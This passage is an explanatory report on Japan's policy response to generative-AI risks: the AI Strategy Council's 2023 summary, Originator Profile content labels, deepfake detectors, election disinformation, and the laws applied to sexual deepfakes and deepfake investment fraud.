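# Japan's AI Strategy Council on disinformation, deepfakes and the misuse of generative AI

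## The AI Strategy Council and the risks it named in 2023

The AI Strategy Council (*AI Senryaku Kaigi*) is a panel of eight outside experts that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government set up in May 2023 to advise it on artificial intelligence. Later that month the members published their first paper, the Tentative Summary of AI Issues, which lists seven risks of generative AI, including AI-assisted crime and disinformation that unsettles society. The members proposed to address these risks with existing laws and new technology, and to consider new rules only where these fell short.

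Generative AI means systems that produce new text, images, sound or video on request. The Council mainly had in mind large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and diffusion models, which make pictures. A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. Disinformation is false information that people spread to deceive, while misinformation is false information they spread without meaning to deceive. Hard law is binding legislation, and soft law is guidance that people can ignore without penalty.

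### The Council, its members and its successors

According to the minutes of the AI Strategy Team (2023), Hideki Murai, a special adviser to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, gathered officials from several ministries on 24 April 2023. They discussed the use of ChatGPT in government work and preparations for the G7, which Japan chaired that year. Kishida announced the expert Council on 9 May, at a meeting with six people in their thirties and forties who worked in the field. According to Jiji Press, in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023), he told them that much would depend on whether government could keep up with the speed of AI.

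That same day, Kishida heard Takahiro Anno, a 32-year-old AI specialist, speak through a device that copied the prime minister's tone and pitch, according to *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (Sim, 2023). The program had needed only two hours of training. The Council held its first meeting two days later.

Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired the council. Arisa Ema of the Institute for Future Initiatives and Yoshihiro Kawahara, a professor of engineering, came from the same university. The council also included a lawyer, Jun Okada, and three company heads: Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka of the data-centre company Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima of the creative agency Cork. The eighth member was Shinichi Yamaguchi, an economist at the International University of Japan who focused on false information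 online.

The government set up the Council by reorganising an older body, the AI Strategy Implementation Council, as Science Japan reported in *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023). An Internal Affairs Ministry chart, *新たなＡＩの検討体制*, shows that the older body had three members, including Kitano. It also places the new Council under the ministers' council on innovation strategy, which the chief cabinet secretary chaired.

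The Council could advise but not legislate. According to its minutes (2023), Kishida closed the first meeting by giving instructions to the AI Strategy Team, which was to work across the ministries under Murai. The experts' conclusions were to inform the government's innovation strategy, its annual economic guidelines and international rule-making. In practice, the roles of advisers and officials overlapped. According to the minutes of the second meeting (2023), held on 26 May, Murai presented the draft of the Tentative Summary to the experts, but the members settled the final wording by themselves in a two-hour session that evening.

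The arrangement lasted until 28 May 2025, when parliament passed the AI Act, Japan's law promoting AI research, development and use. The Council held its fourteenth meeting five days later. According to the Council's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the members that a new headquarters and expert panel would be in place by the autumn, and asked for their continued help there. This seems to have been the Council's last meeting, although the government does not appear to have published a notice dissolving it.

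The AI Strategy Council's work passed to three bodies. The first is the AI Strategic Headquarters (2025), which the prime minister leads and which includes every cabinet minister. It first met on 12 September 2025 and that day created the second body, a council of senior officials chaired by the minister for AI, through its decision *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025). The third is an expert panel that gives the headquarters outside advice and whose members the prime minister appoints. The draft decision *人工知能戦略専門調査会の設置について（案）* (2025) assigned the panel work on the guidelines, investigations and basic plan that the AI Act requires.

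All eight Council members were among the sixteen who attended the expert panel's first meeting (2025) on 19 September, where the members elected Matsuo chair. Matsuo was still chair at the panel's sixth meeting (2026) in June 2026. The advice behind Japanese AI policy since 2023 has therefore come largely from the same people, although the advisory body has changed.

### Two of the seven risks

The council's members wrote the Tentative Summary, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), in fifteen days. They said the field was so new that neither the experts nor the government knew more than anybody else. The seven risks they named were leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data; easier and more sophisticated crime; disinformation that destabilises society; more sophisticated cyberattacks; the misuse of generative AI in schools; copyright infringement; and unemployment. More than two years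 later, *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (Kiuchi, 2025), the slides of the minister then responsible for science policy, still listed the same seven.

The members expected generative AI to make existing crimes easier to commit rather than create new ones. Their main example was the *ore ore* ("it's me") fraud, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money. This is easier for a swindler who can produce a convincing voice, picture or letter at almost no cost. They also worried that people would use chatbots to get instructions for making weapons or illegal drugs. They conceded that search engines already turn up harmful material, but thought that an ordinary person can get the information from a chatbot with less effort and that deleting it is harder.

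The Council pointed to existing laws for all of these risks. It cited Articles 246 and 246-2 of the Penal Code, on fraud and computer fraud; Article 4 of the law against unauthorised computer access, on illicitly obtaining another person's login details; and the statutes on weapons manufacture and cannabis. These laws fit fairly well, because a caller who imitates a grandson's voice to defraud someone commits fraud with or without software, and prosecutors need no new offence. But the Penal Code does not make the caller easier to find or the imitation easier to recognise. For that, the members looked to research on software that suppresses improper answers, better ways of controlling generative models, and why the models behave as they do.

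Disinformation fits the existing law less well. The council's members wrote that AI had "democratised" disinformation operations because anyone could now make material that people cannot tell from the real thing. They noted that people abroad had already used AI-made pictures, posts and fake profiles to manipulate opinion. In Japan, they saw a growing danger that such material would unfairly affect elections or a particular party's image, and that the mass media would report falsehoods as fact.

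The Council relied here on three articles of the Penal Code: Article 230 on defamation, Article 233 on damaging someone's credit or obstructing business by deception, and Article 234 on obstructing business by force. Each protects a particular person or business. A fake that makes false claims about a named candidate may well be defamation, but a fake picture of a flooded town defames nobody, and a prosecutor would have to show that it obstructed someone's work. None of the three articles makes it a crime to mislead the public as such, though the members had just described a harm to the public, namely to democracy and social stability. They had also warned about elections but did not cite the Public Offices Election Act. That omission may mean little, because they wrote "and other laws" after the list, but the three articles look more like the most readily available laws than an answer to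 the problem.

### The order of response

The Tentative Summary calls for developers, service providers and users to first assess the risks themselves and follow existing laws and guidelines. Where a risk has already begun to surface and existing law can deal with it, the authorities should act at once. This action could be as modest as making the existing rules known to the public, the example given in the government's English outline, the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. The government should consider further measures, looking at what other countries had done, only where existing law might not be enough.

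The passages on crime and on disinformation contain the same question, word for word: if current laws, guidelines and enforcement prove insufficient, should the government not consider a response? The members didn't define what would count as insufficient or assign a ministry to check. They were more specific about schools, recording that the education ministry aimed to have guidelines ready before the summer.

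Waiting was easier to defend in May 2023 than it may seem now. The council's members surveyed foreign rules in an annex and found that they were still changing. A committee of the European Parliament had just voted to toughen the EU's draft AI law, after the member states had proposed changes friendlier to innovation. Italy's privacy regulator had suspended ChatGPT and then lifted the suspension. The council's members also reported hearing the view, in both Europe and America, that existing law should be used where possible.

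The council did not reject hard law on principle, and it wanted to avoid treating hard and soft law as an either-or choice. One member had already made this point at the first meeting, arguing that reasonable regulation of grave risks, such as serious human rights violations or interference in democracy, can help companies because they then know what is expected of them. The same member thought it equally wrong to assume that a statute would solve everything. Another member wanted to rely on soft law as far as possible.

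The council's most distinctive proposal was to use new technology to address the risks of new technology. Members cited as precedents web browser filters for harmful content, email spam filters and driver-assistance systems in cars. For generative AI, they hoped for software that detects deepfakes, AI that removes improper AI output, and a mechanism that rates the reliability of content by its source. The precedents make this approach look a little more promising than it is. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is still good, but a single fake picture can do its damage in an afternoon if enough people see it before anyone checks it.

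### What Yamaguchi and the other members added

Days before the meeting of 26 May, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online. Yamaguchi (2023), in *議論用資料*, his slides for the meeting, noted that an account calling itself "Bloomberg Feed" had posted the picture, that share prices had briefly fallen, and that a major Indian television channel had reported the explosion as real. The slides also included a Japanese case from 2022, when someone posted AI-made pictures of flooding in Shizuoka prefecture during an actual flood. Another item was a cheap subscription service for making deepfakes, which people were using for influence operations. The talk of "democratised" fakes in the Tentative Summary probably comes from Yamaguchi, whose slides use the same language.

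Yamaguchi argued against starting with strong regulation such as bans, because they would discourage legitimate uses while illegitimate ones continued less visibly. But Yamaguchi also wanted the authorities to apply existing law as strictly as possible, as a deterrent. This goes further than publicising the rules, although both approaches are described as relying on existing law.

Yamaguchi thought elections and disasters might deserve special treatment, though only after careful study. The slides draw an analogy with privacy law. In a large disaster, a neighbourhood association may share personal data without consent when lives or property are at stake and consent is hard to get. Yamaguchi thought something similar might be possible for AI. The members left the idea out of the Tentative Summary, which warns about elections but proposes nothing specific to them.

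Yamaguchi put most weight on detection, arguing that human literacy could no longer cope with fakes. Everyone, and above all fact-checkers and newsrooms, should therefore have free tools for judging whether AI made a given item. Yamaguchi also wanted platforms to develop such tools and label content accordingly. At the first meeting a member, very likely Yamaguchi, had described a service where anyone could upload a picture and get the probability that AI had produced it.

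At the second meeting, one member (the minutes do not name speakers) doubted that a duty to label AI-made content could be enforced. The member thought unlabelled fakes would be hard to spot and the duty might push their makers underground. They also expected human and machine work to blend until nobody could trace which part was which. This is a serious objection, and it applies to detection as well as labels, because once most pictures have passed through some AI tool, knowing that AI was involved does little to show whether a picture is misleading. The members included detection software in the final paper but left out any duty to label.

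Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of science and technology policy, told the meeting that Taiwan reportedly had a system in which government, companies and experts corrected fake news within two hours. Taro Kono, the digital minister, warned against becoming so preoccupied with risk that Japan avoided using AI at all. The Tentative Summary follows Kono's view fairly closely and even lists the dangers of not using generative AI, but it contains nothing like the Taiwanese system.

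### Sexual images and the source of content

The Tentative Summary does not mention sexual images, and the minutes of the two May meetings do not record anyone raising them. The closest anyone came was when a member described a Twitter account with AI-made photographs of a woman, which had reportedly gained about a million followers in a week. The member feared that someone might use the account for crime, but the woman did not exist, so the example did not involve a victim whose likeness had been stolen.

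The gap follows from how the members sorted the risks, since a faked nude of a private person neither defrauds anyone nor sways an election. The paper's first risk, misuse of personal data, includes the possibility that AI will produce improper information about an individual. Article 230 on defamation might also apply, but the members cited it for political and social disruption. It took time for the top of government to discuss sexual deepfakes by name. At the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters, in September 2025, Junko Mihara, the minister for children's policy, told the cabinet that people were making sexual deepfakes of children and that this violated the children's rights.

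The paper does not name Originator Profile either, the Japanese system that attaches verifiable publisher identities to web content and advertisements, but its half-sentence about rating content by its source contains the underlying idea. Such a mechanism avoids the difficulty that the sceptical member raised about labels, because it shows readers who published the content, regardless of whether AI was used to make it.

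## Originator Profile and false information in elections

Within ten weeks of the Council's brief mention of rating content by its source, the government had named a system for doing so. In early August 2023, it drew up proposals on generative AI for a Council meeting and called for technology to counter AI-made falsehoods. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan eyes tech solutions to combat AI-generated misinformation* (2023), an outline of these proposals listed Originator Profile among the effective measures. The drafters conceded that such tools "are not 100% effective, but are effective". They also wanted technology that identifies AI-generated content.

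The Yomiuri article is reasonable but secondhand evidence that the proposals named Originator Profile. The newspaper relied on unnamed government sources and described an outline, not the finished paper. It also has a stake in the system as a member of the partnership that develops it, which the article does not mention.

### How the label works

Michiko Kuriyama, who comes from the Yomiuri and works for the partnership, compares Originator Profile to a job reference. A stranger's own account of themselves is worth little until somebody with a reputation vouches for it. The minutes of W3C's CCG Asia-Pacific meeting (2026), where Kuriyama presented the system to web engineers, and the report to the Internal Affairs Ministry by the Originator Profile Collaborative Innovation Partnership (2026), *「Originator Profile」の開発と社会実装*, together describe four steps:

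1. A publisher applies to the partnership with its domain name and proof that it exists, such as its company registration. It also names a body that will vouch for it. The Yomiuri would name the newspaper industry's association, which would confirm that the Yomiuri is real and a member.
2. The partnership issues a signed profile and enters it in a registry. A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from the content with a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, and changing a single word breaks the match.
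3. For each article, the publisher uses a separate server to sign the content itself. This second signature, the "content attestation", works only together with the publisher's profile and only on the web domains it specifies.
4. The site's profile sits on the publisher's server, and the attestation goes out with the page. An extension in the reader's browser checks the signatures and shows who runs the site and who wrote the article.

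In Kuriyama's demonstration on the Yomiuri's site, the extension put a white frame around the verified article and greyed out the advertisements, which had no profile. When an advertisement does have a profile, the advertiser's details stay attached to it through the automated auction in which companies buy space on web pages, and the extension shows who placed it.

The developers stressed at a session in Kobe that publishers do not vouch for their own identity, according to W3C's *Originator Profile Overview and further discussions* (2025). So far, however, outside verification has only been simulated. In the trial that ended in March 2026, the partnership certified the publishers itself under the name of a fictional verification bureau. Several media and advertising associations have informally agreed to do the real verification, but the procedures are still under discussion.

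Suppose a regional newspaper reports that polling stations will close at 8 p.m. A reader with the extension sees the newspaper's name and confirmation that the article is verified. If someone copies the page with its label and changes the closing time to 6 p.m., the check fails because the text no longer matches the signature. It would also fail if the unaltered text appeared on an unauthorised domain. But if someone invents a story, adds the newspaper's logo and posts it without a label, the extension has nothing to check, and the reader has to notice that the label is missing. The same happens if the person who altered the real article deletes its label.

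C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, records the provenance, or history, of a picture, video or sound file. Originator Profile instead verifies the organisation behind a page or advertisement.

### Backers, trials and adoption

The partnership had 48 members as of March 2026, including the Yomiuri, Asahi and Nikkei newspapers, the broadcasters NHK and Nippon Television, the advertising agency Dentsu, and News Corp from the United States. Jun Murai, a professor at Keio University, runs the project, and Shigeya Suzuki, also at Keio, leads the technical work. The organisations that would display the label are therefore largely the ones developing it, which helps with adoption but also means that most of the favourable accounts come from interested parties.

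The government funded an eight-month trial from August 2025. Kuriyama counted 16 participating websites, while the partnership's report lists 17, including those of Aichi and Tottori prefectures. Eight of the 17 had only the site-level label, which confirms who runs a site but cannot show whether anyone has altered an article. The other nine, including the Asahi, the Yomiuri and the news agency Jiji Press, also signed individual pages or were still adding that function.

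A second experiment sent labelled advertisements from the two prefectures, Suntory Wellness, Shiseido Japan and Panasonic Connect through a live auction to Japanese news sites. The labels survived the auction, which had been a real worry. The quality figures are harder to read:

| Measure | Trial | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements shown beside unsuitable content | 3.81% | 5.44% |
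| Advertisements that stayed in view (at least half visible for one second) | 69.82% | 50.80% |
| Traffic that did not come from people | 4.72% | 1.4% |

The partnership took the first figure as a sign that labelled trading is safe. But the advertisements ran only on newspaper sites that had signed its charter, and newspapers would probably do well on this measure without any label. The third figure is more than three times the average, although the system's developers promote it as a remedy for advertising fraud. They suspect the cause was AI programs reading the news heavily during the general election of February 2026. They may be right, but they did not test this, and the national averages date from the previous year.

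Readers had hardly begun to use the system, and in March 2026 the browser extension was not yet available to the public. Suzuki said in May that a version for developers would reach browser stores within about a month, and a more polished one by the end of the fiscal year, in March 2027. The partnership also offered publishers a plug-in for WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites, but found that few Japanese newspapers and local governments use WordPress. The partnership has not decided who will pay for the system in the long run, though it is considering fees from publishers, software companies and advertising firms.

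### Where the label falls short

The label identifies a publisher but does not show whether what it publishes is right. The Indian television channel that was fooled by the fake Pentagon picture could have put a valid label on its story. C2PA has the same limit by design. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, implementers are to check whether provenance data is valid, not judge it good or bad. Kuriyama accepts this limit. The partnership keeps no list of trustworthy organisations and wants to give readers the facts they need to decide how far to believe a source. This is a fair reply, but it means the system is far from a cure for false information.

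Honest material may also have no label. A resident who films a flood belongs to no trade association, and a new local news site may not either. The label becomes more useful as more responsible publishers adopt it, as the partnership argues, but wider adoption would also make honest people without a label look more suspicious. Suzuki proposes a better answer, which is to let many organisations issue endorsements under a shared governing body like the one that oversees internet domain names. The software already allows for several issuers, but nobody has yet set up the governing body.

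The most serious weakness is distribution, because false stories spread mostly where the label does not appear. The partnership has left talks with search engines and social networks to the last phase of its plan, which it hopes to reach within three years. Phones are a problem too, because mobile browsers restrict extensions. Suzuki said one member is willing to build the check into its news app. That would help the app's users, but people who see a fake video on a social network would still get no warning.

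Readers may ignore even a visible label. At a ministry panel in 2023, a member named Kurosaka pointed out that many phishing sites now have the browser padlock that once suggested safety, and that most people never look at it (*構成員からのこれまでの主なご意見*, the ministry's 2023 summary of the panel's views). Another member, a social psychologist, described an experiment in which 40% of respondents who skimmed the questions looked up no information. Suzuki is aware that browsers once had a special marker for verified companies, which has since disappeared. He thinks a side panel showing a publisher's country and line of business would be more useful, and planned research on users' reactions for later in 2026. In May, a W3C participant asked him whether the trial had studied the label's effect on what readers trust, and he answered that it had done so only partially.

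### The government's other bet: detection

The Internal Affairs Ministry has funded deepfake detectors as well as the label. Boston Consulting Group (2025), in *事業実施報告書*, its report to the ministry on this programme, traced the work to the Tentative Summary's call for deepfake detection. The consultants found that the available tools could recognise deepfakes of people with more than 90% accuracy, but only under particular conditions. Accuracy fell when image quality was poor or when a fake was made by a method missing from the training data. The second weakness matters more, since people who make fakes can switch to new methods.

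Isao Echizen of the National Institute of Informatics described his group's work on detecting fake faces to the ministry panel in November 2023, according to the minutes of its third meeting (2023). In 2018 the group trained a small neural network to spot altered faces, partly from traces around the eyes and mouth. A later version combined several networks, each examining different features, to handle unfamiliar fakes better. The group then used state research money to build SYNTHETIQ VISION, a program that automatically checks videos of faces, and licensed it to the internet company CyberAgent.

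More recent projects cover more than faces. The electronics company NEC (2026), in *AIを活用した情報コンテンツの真偽判別支援システムの開発・実証*, reported that its improved tool could judge over 80% of the items on which the previous year's version had failed. This is progress on hard cases, but the figure is not an accuracy rate for online content in general. In Fujitsu's state-funded project, *偽情報対策特化型LLMの開発*, engineers trained a language model on news and social media, and it beat the latest cloud models on three disinformation analysis tasks. By March 2026, the ministry's programme had fourteen technology exhibitors at its results event (*成果発信イベント*, 2026), including the AI company Sakana AI, with a system for judging pictures and videos in social media posts.

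In an interview in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Report on the Specific Influence on AI Safety* (2025), a non-profit fact-checking organisation said that current detectors may recognise a fake face but not a fake landscape. It added that they can detect whether AI made something but not whether it is true, so a person still has to decide. The organisation also thought that fakes were improving faster than the countermeasures.

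A detector can examine an anonymous video that no publisher has signed, but it gives only a probability and can become less accurate as fakes improve. Better fakes do not affect whether a label's signature matches, although Boston Consulting Group warned that quantum computers might eventually break today's encryption. Because the two approaches have different weaknesses, it makes sense to fund both. The results so far measure whether a label survives an auction or how often a program spots a fake, and do not show that either approach leaves the public less deceived.

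### Three election cases

Article 235 of the Public Offices Election Act, which the Tentative Summary did not cite, makes it a crime to publish a falsehood about a candidate in order to prevent their election, punishable by up to four years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. It covers deepfakes as well as printed leaflets. However, it applies only to falsehoods published for an electoral purpose, and prosecution usually comes long after the vote.

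In the best-known Japanese case, a fake video of Prime Minister Kishida making remarks he had never made spread on social media in November 2023. Article 235 was of little use because no national election was under way. Defamation law still applied, but prosecutors can bring such a case only if the victim complains, and there does not seem to have been a prosecution. Boston Consulting Group listed the video under political disruption among 26 cases of harm. Its inclusion shows that the fake existed and circulated, but not that it changed anybody's opinion of Kishida. In the same report, the consultants gave politics only medium priority for the new technology, below disasters, fraud and damage to companies.

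The share of false information that involved AI in the July 2025 upper-house election is unknown. The AI Safety Institute published its report three months later, and the fact-checkers it interviewed had no statistics on AI-made falsehoods. They thought such material had been growing in quantity and quality since the second half of 2024. The institute cited a Nikkei article on fake videos of candidates and prime ministers during elections in Taiwan and Japan, but no case from the July campaign. Parliament had changed the election law in March 2025, mainly to require decency in campaign posters, and left false information on social media for further study.

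For the lower-house election of February 2026, the security company GMO Brand Security and the AI company NABLAS collected 3,518,661 items by searching for terms such as party and candidate names, according to GMO Brand Security's *Social Media Research Report on the February 2026 General Election* (2026). The figure covers all the items collected, not only fakes. In their white paper, *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026), the companies caution that using AI does not make something false, and that people often spread misleading material without malice. NABLAS also develops countermeasures under the ministry's programme, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

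Originator Profile was running on newspaper sites during that campaign, and Kuriyama proposes protecting voters from deepfakes as one of its uses. But the extension that displays the label was not public, so ordinary voters could not use it.

The clearest measurements of harm come from Council member Shinichi Yamaguchi, who presented them to the ministry panel in 2023. In a survey covering six false political stories, 26.4% of people had come across at least one, and on average only 13% of those who had seen a story realised it was false. Yamaguchi also showed people false stories damaging to conservative or liberal politicians. Some people stopped supporting the politicians, and weak supporters were the most likely to do so. Because there are many weak supporters, he inferred that false information probably affects election results. The inference is plausible, but the experiment measured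 opinions rather than votes and tested false stories in general, not the added effect of AI. He also found that people most often pass on false stories in conversation, which labels and detectors can't reach.

Much of the official concern is therefore still about what might happen. PwC's *事業実施報告書* (2026), the overall report on the ministry's programme, says that a fake video of a politician could throw the country into crisis. Fact-checkers told the AI Safety Institute that, in what they had seen, AI-made falsehoods abroad were mostly about politics, while in Japan obscene material was more common.

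## Sexual deepfakes, fraud and stolen likenesses

A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. The National Police Agency released its first data on children in sexual deepfakes in December 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates*.

### Children, classmates and celebrities

Police handled 114 cases of AI-made sexual images of children in 2025, four more than in 2024, according to the National Police Agency's *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について* (2026). These are cases that came to police attention, not convictions, and the agency warned that others probably stay hidden. Junior high school pupils were the victims in 66 cases, high school pupils in 32 and primary school pupils in six. In 65 cases the person responsible was a classmate or went to the same school. Adults the child knew, such as teachers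 or parents, were responsible in only seven.

Police handled 123 cases of child sexual deepfakes in the first half of 2026, up from 60 a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). The suspects in 83 of them were pupils at the victim's school. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, because the police had announced leaflets and school talks on the subject, and on 12 March the education ministry asked schools to use these materials. But a doubling within a year is probably too large for better reporting alone to explain.

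In 2025 the police confirmed the use of generative AI in 24 cases and an image-editing app in two. In the other 88, they suspected AI because of what people told them or how the image looked, but could not establish how the image was made. The figures therefore don't show how much of the problem comes from mainstream chatbots and how much from websites built to undress people in photographs.

The agency also described some of the cases. A junior high school boy turned a girl's social media pictures into nudes and sold them to other boys. A man who made such images for a fee took an order from a high school boy, then spread the results online with the boy's permission. A teaching assistant gave someone photographs of girls from his school's graduation album and reposted the altered versions. An unidentified person made a sexual image of a boy they had met online and threatened to spread it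 unless he paid in electronic money.

The police data cover only children, so the evidence on adults comes mainly from arrests. In October 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 31-year-old man from Akita in Japan's first crackdown on AI-made sexual deepfakes of celebrities. Police believed he had made about 20,000 images of 262 women, according to Jiji Press' *Man Held in Japan over Female Celeb Deepfakes Made with AI* (2025). He said he began making them to earn a little money for living expenses and a student loan.

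A second arrest followed in January 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Police Arrest Man over Sexual Deepfakes of Celebrities*, police believed that a man in Sapporo had uploaded at least 2,200 images to paid membership sites since 2023 and earned about 11 million yen. AFP's *Japan arrests man over AI-generated celebrity porn* (2026) reported that he was suspected of making more than 500,000 images. The arrest concerned 14 images.

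### Which laws cover which images

Japan has no national law that specifically makes creating a sexual deepfake a crime, as Tokyo Weekender pointed out in August 2026. Police and prosecutors use four older laws, each written for a different problem.

| Law | What it punishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obscenity (Penal Code, Article 175) | Distributing or publicly displaying obscene material | Images that nobody shares, or that are not explicit enough |
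| Defamation (Penal Code, Article 230) | Publicly damaging someone's reputation | Images that nobody publishes, or about which the victim does not complain |
| Child pornography law | Making, providing or possessing sexual images of a real person under 18 | Adults, and children who do not exist |
| Law on private sexual images | Spreading private sexual images of an identifiable person | On its wording, images that nobody photographed |

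Japan's law on private sexual images, which parliament passed against "revenge porn", fits AI-generated nudes badly because no camera took them. Suppose a 15-year-old boy photographs a classmate at sports day, uses a website to put her face on a generated nude body, and posts the image in a large group chat. If she complains, police can pursue the case as defamation. Murakami (2025), in *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers*, reported that police had referred a boy to prosecutors for defamation over a fake nude of a classmate.

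For years it was unclear whether the child pornography law applied, though it seems the natural choice. The law defines a child as a person under 18, and child pornography as a photograph, digital record or other object that visibly depicts a child in certain sexual poses. In his slides *日本法の児童ポルノの児童性・実在性の立証* (2025), the defence lawyer Toru Okumura presents the difficulty as one of proof, because prosecutors have to show that the person both exists and is a child.

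Courts had faced this problem before generative AI. A man used editing software to make 34 computer graphics from photographs in old books, and sold them online in 2008 and 2009. The trial court found only three of the 34 punishable under the child pornography law, according to Masaki Ueda's note on the 2017 appeal judgment. The higher courts still found him guilty, so an artificial picture could count as child pornography if it depicted a real child. But the result also showed that many such images might fall outside the law.

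In its *国の施策等に関する提案・要望書* (2025), Tottori prefecture complained to the justice minister in April 2025 that the authorities were not strictly enforcing the law against deepfakes. It asked the government to make clear that the law covers an image if the face is recognisably that of a real child, and to consider punishing people for creating digital files as well as physical objects. The same month, the lawyer Takashi Nagase told The Japan Times (2025) that the law was meant to protect real children and that AI had blurred the line between real and fake.

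In June 2026, Nagoya District Court sentenced a former primary school teacher to three years and six months in prison for acts that included possessing AI-made nude images of girls. It was the first time a court had applied the child pornography law to possession of sexual deepfakes, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn*. The images were made with an AI editing site from photographs of pupils. In a related case, a man in his thirties was fined 500,000 yen for combining a girl's face with an AI-made body and passing the image on, according to the Chunichi Shimbun's *盗撮教員グループに性的ディープフェイク提供、30代男性に罰金50万円 名古屋簡裁*.

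The boy in the example would therefore now be at real risk of a child pornography charge, perhaps even if he had kept the picture to himself. But a district court's judgment does not bind other courts. Japan also does not punish children under 14 for crimes, which matters because many of the victims and suspects are in junior high school. In some cases the police give guidance or a warning instead.

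Now suppose the photograph shows a 30-year-old actress and a stranger sells the fake nude online. The child pornography law no longer applies, and the law on private sexual images has the same weakness as before. Obscenity is the simplest charge, and police appear to have relied on it in the Sapporo case. But obscenity law protects public decency, so the outcome depends on how explicit the picture is, not on whether she consented. A fake nude that hides enough may be lawful under Article 175 even if it humiliates her just as much.

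That leaves defamation, but she can complain only once she learns of the picture, which may be long after it has spread. A seller who openly advertises the images as AI-made could also argue that nobody took them for real, though a court might well reject this. If the stranger makes the picture and shows it to nobody, none of the four laws seems to apply. This is the largest gap, and the Nagoya judgment does not close it.

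In August 2026, police arrested a 32-year-old man from Himeji on suspicion of using AI to make nude images of female athletes, including a 12-year-old, and sharing them in a group of more than 1,000 people. A 17-year-old boy had asked him for some of the images, according to Japan Today's *Man arrested for using AI to create nude images*. The charges were defamation and violating the child pornography law. Tokyo Weekender reported that prosecutors were using the defamation charge for one victim, now in her forties, although the original photograph was taken in her first year of junior high school.

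That choice is a little surprising, because the child pornography law might protect the woman too. The man who made the computer graphics had used photographs published between about 1981 and 1999, so many of the girls would have grown up by the time he made his pictures. His case reached the Supreme Court in 2020, and the court held that the person shown need not still be under 18 when someone makes the image. Ueda's *性的姿態の描写についての児童ポルノ提供目的製造罪の成立と描写されている人物がその製造時点において18歳未満であることの要否* discusses this question. Prosecutors may nevertheless have found defamation easier to prove.

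### Tottori's ordinance

Tottori Prefecture acted without waiting for the national government. Since 1 April 2025, its youth ordinance has counted AI-altered images of real minors as child pornography and banned people from making or providing such images of minors in the prefecture, according to Tottori's *SNSやAI等のデジタル技術を使った青少年の犯罪被害の防止*. This definition settles the question that had troubled the courts, at least within the ordinance.

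The prefectural assembly added sanctions on 30 June 2025. Todaii News reported that violators would face an administrative fine, which carries no criminal conviction. The Yomiuri's *生成AIで作られた偽の児童ポルノ、鳥取県が削除を命令できるように条例改正へ* (2025) reported that the limit was 50,000 yen and that the prefecture would gain the power to order deletion. The assembly's opinion on the bill (2025) asked officials to use objective and transparent criteria for these orders and to stop images from spreading, since an order to one offender does little about the copies.

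In a prefectural survey of 400 people in January 2025, 93.5% supported or leaned towards banning AI-made sexual images of minors. People who sent written comments on the first version were more divided. One thought defamation law was the proper remedy, and another objected that a youth ordinance was the wrong tool because adults are victims too.

The second objection is sound, and Tottori has since partly addressed it. A change to its human rights ordinance, in force since 25 January 2026, lets the prefecture ask people to remove posts that violate someone's personal rights, such as honour or privacy. If they refuse, it can order removal, fine them up to 50,000 yen and publish their names. The change covers both adults and children. Still, a fine of that size would hardly deter someone earning millions of yen from fakes, and a prefecture can do little about a website abroad.

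### The minister's answer in parliament

The Tentative Summary did not mention sexual images, so the government had to explain later how its preference for existing law applied to them. On 27 May 2025, the day before parliament passed the AI Act, Toshiko Takeya of the Komeito party asked in committee whether the bill would help prevent AI-made child pornography and private sexual images. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister in charge, answered that the government would apply existing laws first. Where these were hard to apply and people's rights were at risk, it expected to investigate under Article 16 of the bill and then give guidance, advice or information.

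Kokkai Marugoto Navi, an unofficial website that quotes the parliamentary record, points out that Kiuchi's answer gave no time limit for removing an image after a victim reports it, and no standard for deciding when an investigation should lead to a new law. The Council had not set such a standard in 2023 either.

It is unclear whether any Article 16 investigation of sexual deepfakes has reached a conclusion. Tech Jack Solutions' *Japan AI Regulation 2026* reports that the authorities first used the AI Act in January 2026, when they applied its mechanism for publicly naming companies against AI-generated sexual deepfakes. The source is a vendor's blog, which is weak evidence, and the claim needs confirmation from an official document.

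### Investment fraud and false advertisements

Fraud has grown since the Council's 2023 warning. Police counted 9,538 social media investment frauds in 2025, with losses of 127.47 billion yen, both about 50% higher than in 2024. The average loss was about 13.4 million yen. In these frauds, the swindler wins the victim's trust through online messages, without meeting them, and then takes money for a supposed investment or for fees to withdraw the profits.

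These totals include every such fraud, with or without a deepfake, and the police have not separated the share that involved AI. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party cited the totals in *ディープフェイク詐欺広告対策に関する提言* (2026), its proposals of 19 May on deepfake advertisements. The party also noted that only about 40% of the frauds began with an advertisement. The rest began with direct messages, dating apps and other contacts, so even a perfect ban on false advertisements would not stop most of the frauds.

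The party's project team nevertheless had good reasons to start with advertisements. Fraudsters use AI to copy the faces and voices of celebrities, and some advertisements appeared to show Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi recommending an investment on the government's behalf. The party had already asked platforms to act in May 2024. It found that this helped for a while, but losses then rose again.

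The team concluded that existing consumer law does not fit, because it assumes a real business selling a real product. An anonymous group abroad that advertises an imaginary investment falls into what the team called a valley between the ministries' laws. It asked the government to consider legislation with four parts:

- The law would define which advertisements are illegal and might require advertisers to disclose their backers and any use of AI.
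- Platforms would have to verify who an advertiser is before running the advertisement.
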